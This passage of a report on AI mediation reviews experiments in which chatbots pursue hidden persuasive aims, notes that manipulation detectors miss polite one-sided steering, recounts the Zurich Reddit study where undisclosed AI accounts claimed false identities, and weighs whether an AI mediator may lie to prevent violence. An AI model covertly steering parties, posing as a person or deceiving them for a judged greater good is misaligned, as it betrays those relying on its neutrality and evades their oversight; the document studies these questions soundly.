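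Outside public policy, instructions to manipulate sometimes made a difference. On investments, the version told to manipulate strengthened people's beliefs more often than the other version, and on health it got more people to reverse their preference. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so it is unknown whether cues explain those differences. Results also varied by country, with participants in India differing significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. A mediator that seems harmless in tests in London could therefore have a different effect in Delhi, even if it behaved the same way.

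### Why more manipulation did not mean more effect

Surprisingly, a version with more than three times as many manipulative responses was no more effective on public policy. One explanation is that some of these tactics don't work. Akbulut and colleagues found that, among individual cues, appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in the direction the AI was pushing, while speaking badly of other groups and casting doubt on people's surroundings were associated with more.

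These are correlations, and the cause could run the other way. An AI may resort to guilt because the person is already resisting. The researchers also did not correct for the number of comparisons they made, so some of the links may be due to chance.

Shen and colleagues found a similar gap when they had 1,035 people ask an AI for everyday advice, on matters such as loneliness or whether to start investing. They gave some versions of the AI a hidden aim. They then scored the conversations with four existing methods for detecting manipulation or judging persuasion, but the scores did not track how far people's beliefs had moved. Shen and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Sabour and colleagues in which a hidden aim alone was nearly as effective as one combined with explicit psychological tactics.

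An AI may therefore pursue a hidden aim through ordinary, polite, one-sided advice. An AI mediator aiming to settle Northbank at 50 units could give the council thirty courteous and mostly accurate reasons to accept, and none to hold out. The count of manipulative cues would be zero. The count is still useful as a measure of process harm, but a low count is not evidence that the AI did not influence the outcome.

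These results do not show that hiding the aim made the AI more persuasive, because Akbulut and colleagues did not test a version that argued for the same thing openly. The covert versions may have beaten the cards because conversation persuades people more than reading does, even without manipulation. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with an AI moved people's political opinions 41 to 52 per cent further than reading a message it had written.

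A shopping experiment shows more clearly that people can fail to notice a hidden aim. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026), people chose an e-book from a real catalogue with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot actively promoted sponsored books, 61.2 per cent of people picked one, far more than when those books were only displayed prominently. Only 17.9 per cent noticed the promotion, and that fell to 9.5 per cent when the chatbot also had instructions to conceal its intent.

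An e-book costs little, and most people don't mind much which one they get. Northbank's councillors would think harder about water. But they might be no better at spotting a sponsor, because a mediator's suggestions are supposed to favour some options over others.

### Eight weeks of stealth

Hidden persuasion by a chatbot had almost no effect on people's political views in the longest test of it. Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally, without telling them. The second had an ordinary chatbot. The third had an ordinary chatbot, followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

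Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because they put people into persuasive conversations that a chatbot can't force on its users.

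The simplest explanation for the gap is that the policy rarely came up, since people use chatbots for tasks like fixing spreadsheets and planning dinners. If only one person in ten ever raised it, and the hidden argument then worked as well as the open conversation, the average effect would be 0.036 standard deviations, almost exactly what Kalla found. If everyone raised it, the hidden argument would have had about a tenth of the open conversation's effect. The truth could lie anywhere between these two cases, so hidden persuasion could be powerful but limited by how rarely the subject comes up, or weak even when it does.

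Hidden persuasion may also be weaker than open persuasion. An argument slipped into an answer about something else has to be short, and the experiments on open persuasion suggest that the number of claims matters a great deal. People asking for help with a budget may skim past a remark about trade policy. Timing could also contribute, since the open conversation came at the end and arguments from the first few weeks had time to fade.

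The gap probably exists because the open conversation was a whole conversation on the subject, not because it was open. *Just the Facts* found no detectable difference when people knew that the AI would try to persuade them. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026), an experiment with 1,500 people, found that disclosing the intent to persuade made a chatbot less persuasive.

This experiment qualifies the kind of result that Kalla had earlier helped produce. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, found in survey experiments with 19,145 people that AI outperformed standard campaign advertisements. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026), an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that if such results carried over to the world, there should be signs of it by now, and that there aren't. Simon (2026),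 in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, also doubts that skill in a conversation turns easily into influence outside it. These points are strong for elections, because a campaign first has to get voters to talk to its chatbot.

### What carries over to a dispute

A mediator doesn't have that problem. Northbank's council might not mention economic policy to a chatbot for eight weeks, but it has to discuss water to settle the river dispute, and every session with the mediator is about little else. Kalla's reason for calm therefore mostly doesn't apply to mediation. The conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied are a closer match, since people talked at length about what the AI was secretly trying to change.

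The fading of effects is also less reassuring in a dispute than in a survey, where an attitude that drifts back over six months does little harm. A council that votes on an agreement on the evening of a persuasive conversation decides when the effect is strongest, and the agreement stays in force after the effect has faded. Waiting a few weeks before the vote would only partly help. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion*, between 36 and 42 per cent of the immediate effect of talking with GPT-4o remained after a month.

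People may also resist persuasion less when it comes from an AI than from a person. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which people discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some people believed they were talking to a human. Those who knew it was an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. They seemed to think there was no point in trying to change its mind. *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* (Walsh, 2025) reports Stanford research suggesting that people who would ignore an argument from a human may find it more credible from an AI.

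This could be useful to a mediator. Northbank's council might dismiss a point about the southern intake when Southbank's mayor makes it, but consider it properly when the AI does. That helps only if the point is sound. And the parties to a dispute do have a reason to argue back, because their arguments may lead the mediator to change its proposal.

How much people trust AI also seems to matter. Costello and colleagues found that people who trusted AI more moved further in whichever direction the model argued, while frequent AI users moved less. If Northbank's councillors rarely use AI and have heard that this one is neutral, they may be the most exposed. If two delegations trust the same mediator to different degrees, the more trusting one might concede more.

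A mediator seeking a settlement has an easier job than a campaigner in one respect, because it only has to make each town less sure of its own case, not convince either of anything new. In *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, an AI talked with people to try to strengthen or weaken their political views. The AI reduced their confidence for up to 21 days, but there was no evidence that it could increase their confidence. If the same is true of a town's confidence in its blockade, an AI could lower both sides' minimums more easily than it could raise them. Sometimes that would be a healthy correction, since parties are often too optimistic. But the experiment can't distinguish people who lost unwarranted confidence from people whom the AI talked out of a good case.

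However, parties to a dispute have protections that survey participants lack. They have something to lose, so they should pay more attention, and they often know the subject well. Many have lawyers or engineers who will read the mediator's claims soon afterward, and an opponent eager to find mistakes in them.

Knowing the subject may protect people less than one would hope. Hackenburg and colleagues found that AI outperformed human persuaders by 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and by 5.4 points among those who knew more. None of them knew the issue from long experience, as the river engineers do, so real expertise might offer better protection.

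An opponent is a good fact-checker only for claims it hears and wants to refute. Southbank wouldn't hear the lie about its three months of supplies, because the AI tells it privately to the other side in caucus. Even if Southbank did hear it, it might keep quiet, since the lie makes it look strong. A mediator who wants a settlement benefits most from exaggerating each side's strength to the other, and neither side has much reason to correct exaggerations of its own strength.

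None of these experiments tested people in a real dispute. The participants were mostly paid volunteers from online panels and stood to lose at most a small bonus. Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test professional negotiators or face-to-face conversations, and Akbulut and colleagues studied only individuals talking to an AI, not delegations. The live mediation experiments, such as the one about the basketball jersey, used invented disputes. The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders came from a real conflict, but nobody measured whether the AI persuaded them of anything.

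The size of the effect in mediation is therefore unknown. A 13-point shift on an attitude scale can't be converted into units of water. A councillor could come to think that 50 units is fairer than she had supposed and still vote against it because her voters wouldn't forgive her.

Testing a hidden aim on real parties would also be hard to justify. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich had undisclosed AI accounts argue with people on a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds. According to *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), moderators and users objected that nobody had consented, the accounts had adopted false identities and the researchers had profiled people. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The forum's users had at least chosen to debate their views. A couple dividing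 their home, or a town deciding whether to give up its blockade, would have far more to lose from unknowingly taking part in such a test.

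## What the parties must agree to, and what the rules require

Nobody told the Reddit users what was happening, so they had no chance to refuse. The operator of an AI mediator can ask both sides for consent before the talks start, and mediators' existing principle of self-determination indicates what it should ask. The *Model Standards of Conduct for Mediators* (2005), from the American Arbitration Association, the American Bar Association and the Association for Conflict Resolution, define self-determination as a "voluntary, uncoerced decision in which each party makes free and informed choices". Those choices cover the mediator, the process and the final terms, and a party can make them at any stage, including the choice to leave.

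A signature on the final agreement is therefore not enough to show that a party consented to the mediation process. If Northbank's council votes for 50 units of water after a mediator has secretly filtered its messages for six weeks, it has chosen the outcome without consenting to the filtering.

### What an informed choice requires

Both towns need to know who runs the AI, who pays for it and who can change its instructions. A mediator paid by a regional government that wants the bridge open has a conflict of interest. The Model Standards already require mediators to disclose such conflicts, and let them continue if all the parties agree. But if a conflict might reasonably seem to undermine the integrity of the mediation, the mediator has to withdraw even when both parties want to carry on.

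The operator should also disclose the AI's aim, meaning both its instructions and what its training rewarded. Under the Model Standards, mediators should not accept a fee that depends on the result of the mediation or the size of the settlement. A company that charges for each signed agreement has the incentive this rule is meant to remove, and a developer who rewards an AI for signatures builds a similar incentive into the system.

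People who are told an AI's method but not its aim can be badly informed. In the experiment behind *Personalized to Persuade* (2026), the researchers told some participants that an AI assistant would use their occupation and hobbies to tailor its answers. They told no participants, even afterwards, that they had instructed it to argue that experts were exaggerating a risk. The researchers thought this acceptable because the city in the scenario and its flood barriers were fictional, but the towns will have to live with whatever agreement they sign.

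A description of the methods is specific enough if a party could recognise a technique when it happens and could have refused it separately. "The AI removes insults but leaves every offer, deadline and threat unchanged" meets this test, but "The AI may use communication techniques that support agreement" is too vague because it could cover anything from tact to lying. The operator doesn't have to reveal each question in advance, and a notice too long for councillors to read would not inform them. The notice should give the details that might lead a reasonable council to refuse, including any shift in outcomes that the operator has already found.

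Private sessions need their own rule. The Model Standards forbid a mediator from passing on, "directly or indirectly", what it learned in a private session without the consent of the person who disclosed it. "Indirectly" would cover a proposed trade-off that reveals Northbank's fear of a dry August.

Each council can agree to the process on its town's behalf, but some methods affect people individually. If the AI infers from a councillor's messages that she is anxious and chooses its words accordingly, a council vote doesn't count as her consent. The operator should ask her privately, and she should be able to refuse without her colleagues finding out.

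The parties must be able to withdraw in practice as well as on paper. If the only alternative to the AI is a blockade, few councils will leave, however badly the AI treats them, so the operator should have a human mediator ready to take over. Withdrawing can also reveal information, because if Northbank drops the AI an hour after a private session about its reservoirs, Southbank will wonder what the session was about. Neither town can take back what the AI has already used, since deleting Northbank's confidences doesn't undo a proposal that drew on them.

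### A notice for the two towns

A notice that meets this standard can be fairly short. In this example, an invented company called Fairwater runs the mediator.

> **To the councils of Northbank and Southbank**
>
> 1. Fairwater runs this AI mediator. The regional government pays us a fixed fee, whether or not you settle. It wants the bridge to stay open and has told us it has no preference about how you divide the water. It cannot read your messages or instruct the AI.
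> 2. We have instructed the AI to help you look for terms that both councils prefer to no agreement. If it finds none, it will tell you. The model's developer trained it partly on users' approval, which can make it too agreeable.
> 3. The AI removes insults from messages it passes on. It does not change or omit offers, deadlines, threats or reasons. You will see the edited version before it is sent, and the other council will see that the AI has edited it.
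> 4. What you write in a private session stays there unless you mark it for sharing. The AI will ask you before it makes a proposal that could reveal something you told it privately. It refuses all questions about the other council's limits, so you cannot infer anything from a refusal.
> 5. The AI suggests terms only when both councils ask. It may argue that your position is weak, and will show you its evidence, except for evidence it holds in confidence. It must not tell you anything that contradicts the information it has.
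> 6. The AI does not try to infer anyone's mood or personality unless that person has agreed.
> 7. In past disputes we handled, the side that the AI summarised second did slightly worse, so you will receive both summaries at once, side by side.
> 8. Either council can switch to a human mediator at any time without giving a reason. We will tell the other council only that the mediator has changed. We will then delete your private messages, except for a sealed copy that an independent examiner can open if either council complains of deception.
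> 9. No agreement binds you until your council has voted on it, at least seven days after receiving the final text.

The towns could agree to other terms. If their councils want a more active mediator, it would be equally legitimate to let it propose a schedule whenever it finds one.

Clause 5 of the notice promises that a language model will behave in a certain way, and Fairwater can keep that promise only if it has tested the model and goes on checking it. But the promise is specific enough for someone to find out whether Fairwater broke it. Before anyone signs, a person from Fairwater should also ask each delegation to explain the notice in its own words, for example by answering, "What happens if you tell the AI the lowest share you would accept?"

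### The University of Zurich's experiment

Researchers put AI accounts on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum without asking anyone's consent, and some of their reasons could tempt a mediator too. For each post, language models wrote 16 possible replies, another model picked one, and one of the accounts posted it. For some replies, the models also received the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the person's past posts. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the accounts posted 1,783 comments and earned 137 "deltas", which users award to a comment that has changed their view.

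The forum's moderators published the researchers' defence along with their own objections (CMV Mod Team (2025), in *META*). The researchers argued that they had checked every comment for harm, that people come to this forum to ask for arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. Their best argument was that disclosure would have made the study unfeasible. Tomaino found that people argue back less when they know they are talking to an AI, so a study with labelled accounts would have measured something else.

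But the users had invited arguments from other people, under rules that banned hidden bots. The moderators say they would have refused permission if the researchers had asked. Expecting a refusal is a poor reason not to ask, since it suggests that the people affected would object.

Checking the comments for harm also did not prevent deception. The AI posed as a male survivor of statutory rape on one account and as a trauma counsellor on another. *How Far Did They Go?* analysed 1,532 of the comments after Reddit allowed their release. In 43 per cent, the AI claimed an identity, such as a profession or an ethnic background, and in 65 per cent it appealed to personal experience, which a language model doesn't have.

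A spokesperson told 404 Media that the university's ethics committee had called the study "exceptionally challenging" (*Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*). The committee had advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, but its advice was not legally binding. The moderators say the researchers later switched from arguments based on general values to personalised ones without consulting the committee again.

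In Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025), the bioethicist Samia Hurst says researchers can do without consent only if the risk is no greater than in daily life, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. They must tell participants what happened as soon as possible afterwards and let them withdraw their data. Researchers studying a community also need permission from whoever is responsible for it, which in the Reddit study meant the moderators. Hurst thinks the fake trauma therapist probably took the study out of the low-risk category, but admits that a committee might not have predicted it.

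The university maintained that the risks were minimal. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) quotes two researchers who disagreed. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist, called it one of the worst violations of research ethics she had ever seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots, and whether the forum could serve its purpose if they didn't. That loss of trust would also harm users who never received one of the comments. Similarly, a single mediator caught lying to Northbank could make every other town in the region wary of mediation.

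The profiling model's instructions, which 404 Media reproduces, falsely stated that the users had given informed consent, and told the model not to worry about ethics or privacy. A model can't check whether a claim of consent is true. An operator could falsely write "Both councils have agreed to these methods" into an AI mediator's instructions, so the proof of consent has to be somewhere the councils themselves can see it.

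The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning, and the researchers decided not to publish their results.

### When consent is doubtful

Could the towns agree in advance to techniques that nobody describes to them? People sometimes consent after only a general warning. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), participants learned before they agreed that some of the information might be inaccurate, and those whom the AI had argued towards a conspiracy theory received a correction before they left. Participants therefore knew what kind of deception to expect, and the researchers limited how long it lasted.

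A mediator could use a similar approach for small secrets. The councils might let the AI hold back an offer that arrives during a quarrel for up to a day, without announcing each delay. They would know in advance what kind of information the AI might withhold and the most harm that could do. An agreement that the AI may do "whatever helps" has no such limit, so the parties can't judge what they are giving up.

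The towns might go further and agree, with good legal advice, that the AI may lie to them about each other's strength whenever that would prevent a blockade. It would be hard to call this choice uninformed. But the agreement would probably defeat itself, because a council that remembered it would ignore the AI's warnings, just as Northbank ignored the mediator it knew would always say "strong". The lie could work only on councillors who had forgotten the agreement or never understood it, and their consent counts for least. The announced disclosure rule avoided this problem because Northbank knew how often "strong" would be false.

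Threats make consent harder to judge. Southbank's mayor has promised to clear the bridge by force, so Northbank agrees to mediation partly out of fear. If that made its consent invalid, nobody could mediate a war. The United Nations' *Guidance for Effective Mediation* (2012) accepts that consent may start with a single issue, come from only some of the parties, or disappear later when an armed group splits. A mediator can reasonably rely on consent given out of fear of the conflict itself, provided the mediator has not added to the danger.

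Fear of an attack explains why Northbank would agree to talk, but it doesn't show that Northbank accepts being deceived during the talks. The operator can keep agreeing to talk separate from accepting deception by offering every party the same protections, however desperate it is, and a choice between the AI and a human. A threat by the regional government to cut Northbank's grants unless it accepts this particular AI is different, because that pressure comes from the mediator's own side and directly affects the choice of mediator. In family disputes, the threat may come from the other party. A woman who is afraid of her former husband may accept a shared chat with him because he insists on it, so somebody has to ask her about it separately. The Model Standards require a mediator who learns of domestic abuse or violence between the parties to take appropriate steps, which can include ending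 the mediation.

Leaders can agree to how a mediator treats their own delegation, but they have less authority over how it treats everyone else. The UN guidance warns mediators not to assume that the parties represent the wider public. Northbank's council can let the AI argue with its negotiators, but that doesn't entitle the AI to send residents personalised messages before a referendum on the deal. Hurst makes a similar point about communities, that the moderators' permission would have been necessary but would not have replaced telling the users.

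The Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders whom Konya and colleagues studied had even less authority, since nobody had elected them. Political leaders can learn from their demands what some people on both sides would accept, but the demands can't commit anyone who did not take part. For formal talks, the UN recommends that mediators encourage the parties to consult their supporters, including the rank and file, and keep civil society informed as far as confidentiality allows. It accepts that a ceasefire may need quick talks among a few people. Even then, the leaders could publish the notice describing the AI immediately and the confidential details later.

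Two parties can also sign the same notice without understanding it equally well. Suppose Southbank employs an engineer who has used the system in ten other disputes and noticed that its proposals favour whichever side lists more reasons. Northbank's councillors have never used it, so their consent is less informed than Southbank's. Under the Model Standards, a mediator should look for changes that would help a party who has trouble understanding the process. Fairwater could give Northbank a practice session and an independent adviser, and it should tell both towns about the pattern once it learns of it. It could not make the towns equally skilled, just as a human mediator cannot give both sides equally good lawyers.

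### What mediators' own codes forbid

American mediators' codes clearly prohibit lying. Under the Model Standards, a mediator "shall not knowingly misrepresent any material fact or circumstance" during a mediation. According to the introduction, "shall" marks a requirement, and there is no exception for helpful lies. Mediators also may not undermine a party's self-determination to raise settlement rates or because a programme's administrators want results. But the Standards have the force of law only where a court or regulator adopts them, and their drafters had human mediators in mind. If a developer trains an AI to maximise signatures and it sends a false message, it may be unclear whether anyone "knowingly" misrepresented anything.

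The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 518* (2025) is stricter about lawyers who mediate. A lawyer negotiating for a client may bluff about what the client would accept because everyone expects it, but a lawyer acting as a mediator may not, because the parties have no reason to be on guard against a neutral. For example, a mediator may not tell a party that "this is the best offer the opposing party will make" when the mediator knows that it isn't. This is a change from 2006, when the association said that mediators should not be held to a stricter standard of truthfulness than lawyers who represent clients.

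A mediator can still report one side's bluff to the other, as long as it attributes the statement and doesn't vouch for it. Even after learning in private that Southbank would accept 40 units, the AI could write, "Southbank's position is that it will not accept less than 50 units," but it could not add that it thinks Southbank means it.

The opinion also tells lawyer-mediators not to state that a settlement is in a party's best interest, since the party might take that as a lawyer's advice. They may still give truthful information that makes the answer obvious. This rule would be awkward for a chatbot, which will readily tell people that an offer looks good for them. However, the opinion applies only to lawyers and does not discuss AI. The American Arbitration Association's *Taking ABA Ethics Opinion 518 for a Test Drive* points out that it is also advisory, though influential. A lawyer who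 knowingly let an AI send false messages would have trouble disowning them, but one who supervises hundreds of automated disputes and never reads the private chats could honestly claim not to have known about such messages.

International mediators have looser guidance. The UN asks them to be transparent and even-handed in managing the process, to agree ground rules with the parties, and to refuse outside support with conditions that would affect their impartiality. It also recognises that a mediator may draw on incentives or disincentives that other governments offer. The guidance doesn't expressly forbid lying. A mediator who deceived both sides would be hard to call transparent, but could argue that the word refers to how the talks are run, not to every statement made in them.

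Newer guidance on AI focuses on disclosure. Virginia Courts' *Best Practices for the Use of Artificial Intelligence and Other Technology* tells mediators to disclose their use of technology, get every party's informed consent and let people opt out of the mediation if they are uncomfortable. It also warns against misleading the parties about the type or purpose of the technology. That would rule out secret editing by an AI. But if both towns know about the AI and have agreed to it, the advice doesn't address whether what it tells them about each other is true. According to UMass Amherst (2026), two organisations that work on online dispute resolution have also issued guidance for mediators, arbitrators, lawyers and judges on when and how to use AI. This guidance builds on 2022 standards that the International Organization for Standardization adopted in 2025.

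### What EU law bans

The European Union's AI Act applies to AI systems directly, whoever uses them. The EU amended it in July 2026, adding new bans on sexual deepfakes to Article 5, but the ban on manipulation in Article 5(1)(a) still has its original wording. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's compilation, gives the amended text. The ban applies when all of these conditions hold:

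1. The AI system uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect is to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, they take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to them or to someone else, or is reasonably likely to.

The lie about Southbank's supplies easily meets the first three conditions, so whether the ban applies depends on the fourth. If the lie leaves Northbank with so little water that its taps run dry in August, the harm is probably significant. If Northbank gets as much water as it would have without the lie, the ban may not apply. In Akbulut and colleagues' terms, the AI Act requires outcome harm, or a reasonable likelihood of it, whereas the American codes forbid process harm by itself.

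The ban covers likely harm, so a mediator's reckless lie could still violate it even if the lie happened to turn out well. One defense might be that the lie prevented a fight on the bridge and so left nobody worse off overall, but Article 5 doesn't specify whether harm avoided can be set against harm caused. The ban probably doesn't cover accidental steering, such as the shift in donations away from the women's fund, because it includes the word "purposefully".

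Article 5(1)(b) separately bans AI that exploits people's vulnerability due to age, disability or their social or economic situation, again only where significant harm results or is reasonably likely. This might protect a tenant facing eviction, but probably not a councillor whom the AI has kept awake until three in the morning, because the article doesn't list exhaustion as a source of vulnerability.

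Consent matters in EU law too. According to Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, the Commission contrasts banned manipulation with "lawful persuasion", which is transparent, supports free and informed consent, and complies with other laws. A mediator that followed the notice above would have a good case that its persuasion was lawful. In its own guidelines, *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, the Commission expects companies that supply chatbots to build in safeguards against harmful manipulation, and those who use the chatbots not to bypass them. Both Fairwater and the developer of its model could therefore be responsible.

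The Act doesn't apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. If an army used its own AI to negotiate a local truce, the Act might not apply, even though the stakes would be far higher than in most disputes it covers.

AI companies must also design their systems so that people can tell they are dealing with AI. Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) explains that this duty applies in addition to the ban on manipulation, which is much narrower. The duty is one of the transparency rules in Article 50, which have applied since 2 August 2026 (COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI*). A mediator that introduced itself as an AI would comply with this duty even if it then lied about the warehouses.

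### What AI developers promise

The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, calls for developers of the most powerful models to assess the risk of harmful manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers. Ministers negotiating a peace treaty would fit that description better than two town councils. In either case, the code covers how a developer manages risk across a whole model, not whether one message was true. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also addresses risk at the level of the model. Its September 2025 version added a threshold for models that could manipulate people well enough to cause severe harm on a large scale.

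Anthropic and OpenAI also publish documents about how their models should behave in individual conversations, and these come much closer to mediators' codes. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude tells the model to avoid even white lies, as well as false impressions created by true statements or selective framing. That covers both the lie about supplies and the note that lists only agreements. OpenAI's *Model Spec*, in its 2025 versions, asks models by default not to mislead users, either through false statements or by withholding something that would change their understanding. *How Far Did They Go?* notes that OpenAI's usage policies also restrict disinformation and require disclosure when people are dealing with an automated system.

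In mediation, such rules have to let the AI keep confidences. It can do this without misleading anyone if both towns know that it keeps them.

Published principles also don't guarantee that a model will follow them. Costello and colleagues gave four models permission to invent evidence and found that their behaviour varied widely. Developers revise their principles often, and a mediation company may use an older model or one from a developer with no such principles. The towns should therefore ask Fairwater which model it uses and put the rules they care about into their own agreement.

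### A lie that keeps the peace

Suppose Northbank believes the lie about Southbank's supplies and calls off the blockade, but still gets 55 units, and nobody is hurt. The table shows which rules the lie would break, leaving aside whether an emergency could justify it.

| Rule | Would it catch the lie? | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Model Standards | Yes | Written for human mediators, and binding only where adopted |
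| American Bar Association opinion | Yes, if a lawyer-mediator knowingly makes or endorses the claim | Advisory, and only for lawyers |
| United Nations guidance | Unclear | Asks for transparency but has no express ban on lying |
| Virginia Courts' advice on consent | No, if the parties know about the AI and its purpose | Covers disclosure of the technology |
| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Probably not | Requires significant harm or a reasonable likelihood of it |
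| EU code of practice | No | Covers how developers manage large-scale risks |
| Google DeepMind's framework | No | Covers severe harm on a large scale |
| Anthropic's and OpenAI's documents on model behaviour | Yes, on paper | The model may not comply, and the developer can change the text |

The professional codes that forbid this lie outright were written for human mediators, and the law that applies directly to AI systems mainly addresses harm. The lie might therefore break neither the codes nor the law if the company running the AI mediator employs no lawyer or certified mediator. The towns can close much of this gap by making the notice part of their contract with Fairwater. If clause 5 is a binding promise, Northbank can complain about the lie without proving that it lost any water.

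## Whether averting violence can justify deceiving the parties

American mediators' codes forbid all lying, even to save lives. Suppose Northbank has blockaded the bridge. At ten at night, Southbank's mayor tells the AI in caucus that forty armed men will clear it at dawn. Thirty lorry drivers from other towns, trapped by the blockade, are asleep in their cabs on the bridge. The AI could falsely tell the mayor that Northbank has just agreed to lift the blockade at noon. He would probably believe it and call off his men.

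### The argument for lying

The strongest case for sending the message runs as follows:

1. Unless someone stops them, the mayor's men will attack at dawn and probably kill people.
2. The drivers are in danger and never agreed to the risk.
3. The false message would probably stop the attack, and nothing honest would stop it in time.
4. The lie would do much less harm than the attack, even counting the damage to trust in mediators.
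5. It is permissible to deceive someone to prevent much greater harm to people who never agreed to it, if no honest method would work.
6. The AI may therefore send the message.

Immanuel Kant rejected the fifth premise in a notorious 1797 essay. He thought you may not lie even to a murderer who comes to your door and asks whether your friend is at home. If you say your friend is out, and he has slipped out without your knowing, the murderer may meet him in the street, and Kant thought you would then be to blame for his death. *Bidding Farewell to Kant's Murderer at the Door* (2025) points out that the essay is about law, not ethics, and calls its argument that a right to lie would undermine contracts "woefully inadequate".

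Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, finds a better answer in Kant's own theory. An action passes one of Kant's tests if it would still achieve its purpose even if everyone in the same position did it. Korsgaard thinks lying to the murderer passes, because he assumes you don't know what he is planning and so would believe you even if everyone lied to murderers. *Kantian Maxims and Lying* argues that this test rules the lie out. Every lie fails another of Kant's tests, which requires that the other person could possibly agree to how you are treating them. Korsgaard concludes that lying would always be wrong in an ideal world, but that we need special principles for dealing with evil. In his lectures, Kant himself called a lie told to someone who would abuse his honesty "a weapon of defense".

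But the mayor has been open with the AI. If mediators routinely lied to people who confided such plans, he would expect a lie and ignore it. Korsgaard accepts that her argument might fail for a murderer who announced himself. Her argument works better for an AI that had learned of the attack some other way, without the mayor knowing.

The philosopher Sissela Bok thinks that if you may use force to stop a murder, you may surely lie to stop it. Mahon (2024), in *Why deception is worse than coercion*, recounts Joseph Betz's reply that police who have surrounded a house where a murderer is hiding may storm it, and kill him if he fights back, but may not lure him out by falsely promising that he won't be prosecuted for murder. Mahon agrees, and adds that a person facing a gun at least knows what is happening and can look for a way to resist, whereas the victim of a lie helps the liar without realising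 it.

Betz's example is persuasive partly because the lie is an official promise about the law. If the police falsely shouted that they had run out of tear gas, fewer people would object. Mahon's comparison also assumes that the force and the deception do equal harm, but a lie that sends forty men home does much less harm than shooting at them.

Christopher Nathan's work on undercover policing better supports the defender. According to *Review of “The Ethics of Undercover Policing”*, Nathan argues that people responsible for a wrongful threat lose their claim against deception that averts it, provided the deception is necessary and proportionate. On this account, deceiving innocent people can be justified only as a lesser evil, and they may be entitled to reparation. The mayor would then have no complaint about the false message, but Northbank's council would, because the AI falsely claimed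 that the council had made a concession.

However, someone has to decide whose threat is wrongful. The mayor will say that the blockade was the original wrong and that he is defending his town. The sleeping drivers make this case fairly easy, since nothing Northbank did could justify endangering them. If only the blockaders were on the bridge, a mediator who decided whose threat was wrongful would be taking a side in the dispute.

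### What hostage negotiators do

Hostage negotiators have faced this choice many times. Faure (2015), in *Negotiating Hostages with Terrorists*, reports that some experienced people, including heads of police, think negotiators should promise hostage-takers everything and deliver nothing. In Colombia, military intelligence spent months winning the trust of FARC guerrillas, then convinced commanders that headquarters wanted their hostages moved. Fifteen hostages, including Senator Betancourt, left by helicopter and were freed without anyone firing a shot.

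Practitioners disagree about whether this is a good model. In an earlier article, *Negotiating with Terrorists*, Faure describes guidelines that accept lies in such critical situations but also advise negotiators to play for time. *Crisis Negotiation Leadership*, a paper on police ethics, argues that trust takes time to build and that commanders should allow more time when talks are making progress. Mahon cites crisis negotiators who oppose lying because good outcomes depend on trust.

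A police negotiator also works openly for one side, so a hostage-taker has reason to expect deception. The mayor confided in the AI because he thought it was neutral. The Colombian rescue is a good argument for letting an opponent deceive a kidnapper, but a much weaker one for letting a neutral mediator do so.

### Bok's test of public justification

Bok wants would-be liars to seek outside opinions because liars easily convince themselves that their cause is good, while their victims seldom agree. Fullinwider paraphrases her test in *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*. Would-be liars first ask themselves whether there is an honest alternative, what good and harm the lie would do, and how it would affect truthfulness in general. They then put their reasons to other people, including "persons of all allegiances". The lie is justified only if a reasonable public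 that knew about it would accept it. If there is no time to ask anyone, would-be liars have to imagine the answer or defend themselves afterwards.

A fair panel for the bridge would include Southbank residents and the families of the mayor's men, as well as the drivers. Some of those families might be grateful, since their relatives could have died too. But the panel would probably begin by asking why the AI didn't wake the drivers. It could have sent them a warning, called the police, or told the mayor it was about to do both. Each would reveal something he said in confidence, but none requires a lie. The hardest premise to establish is that nothing honest would work.

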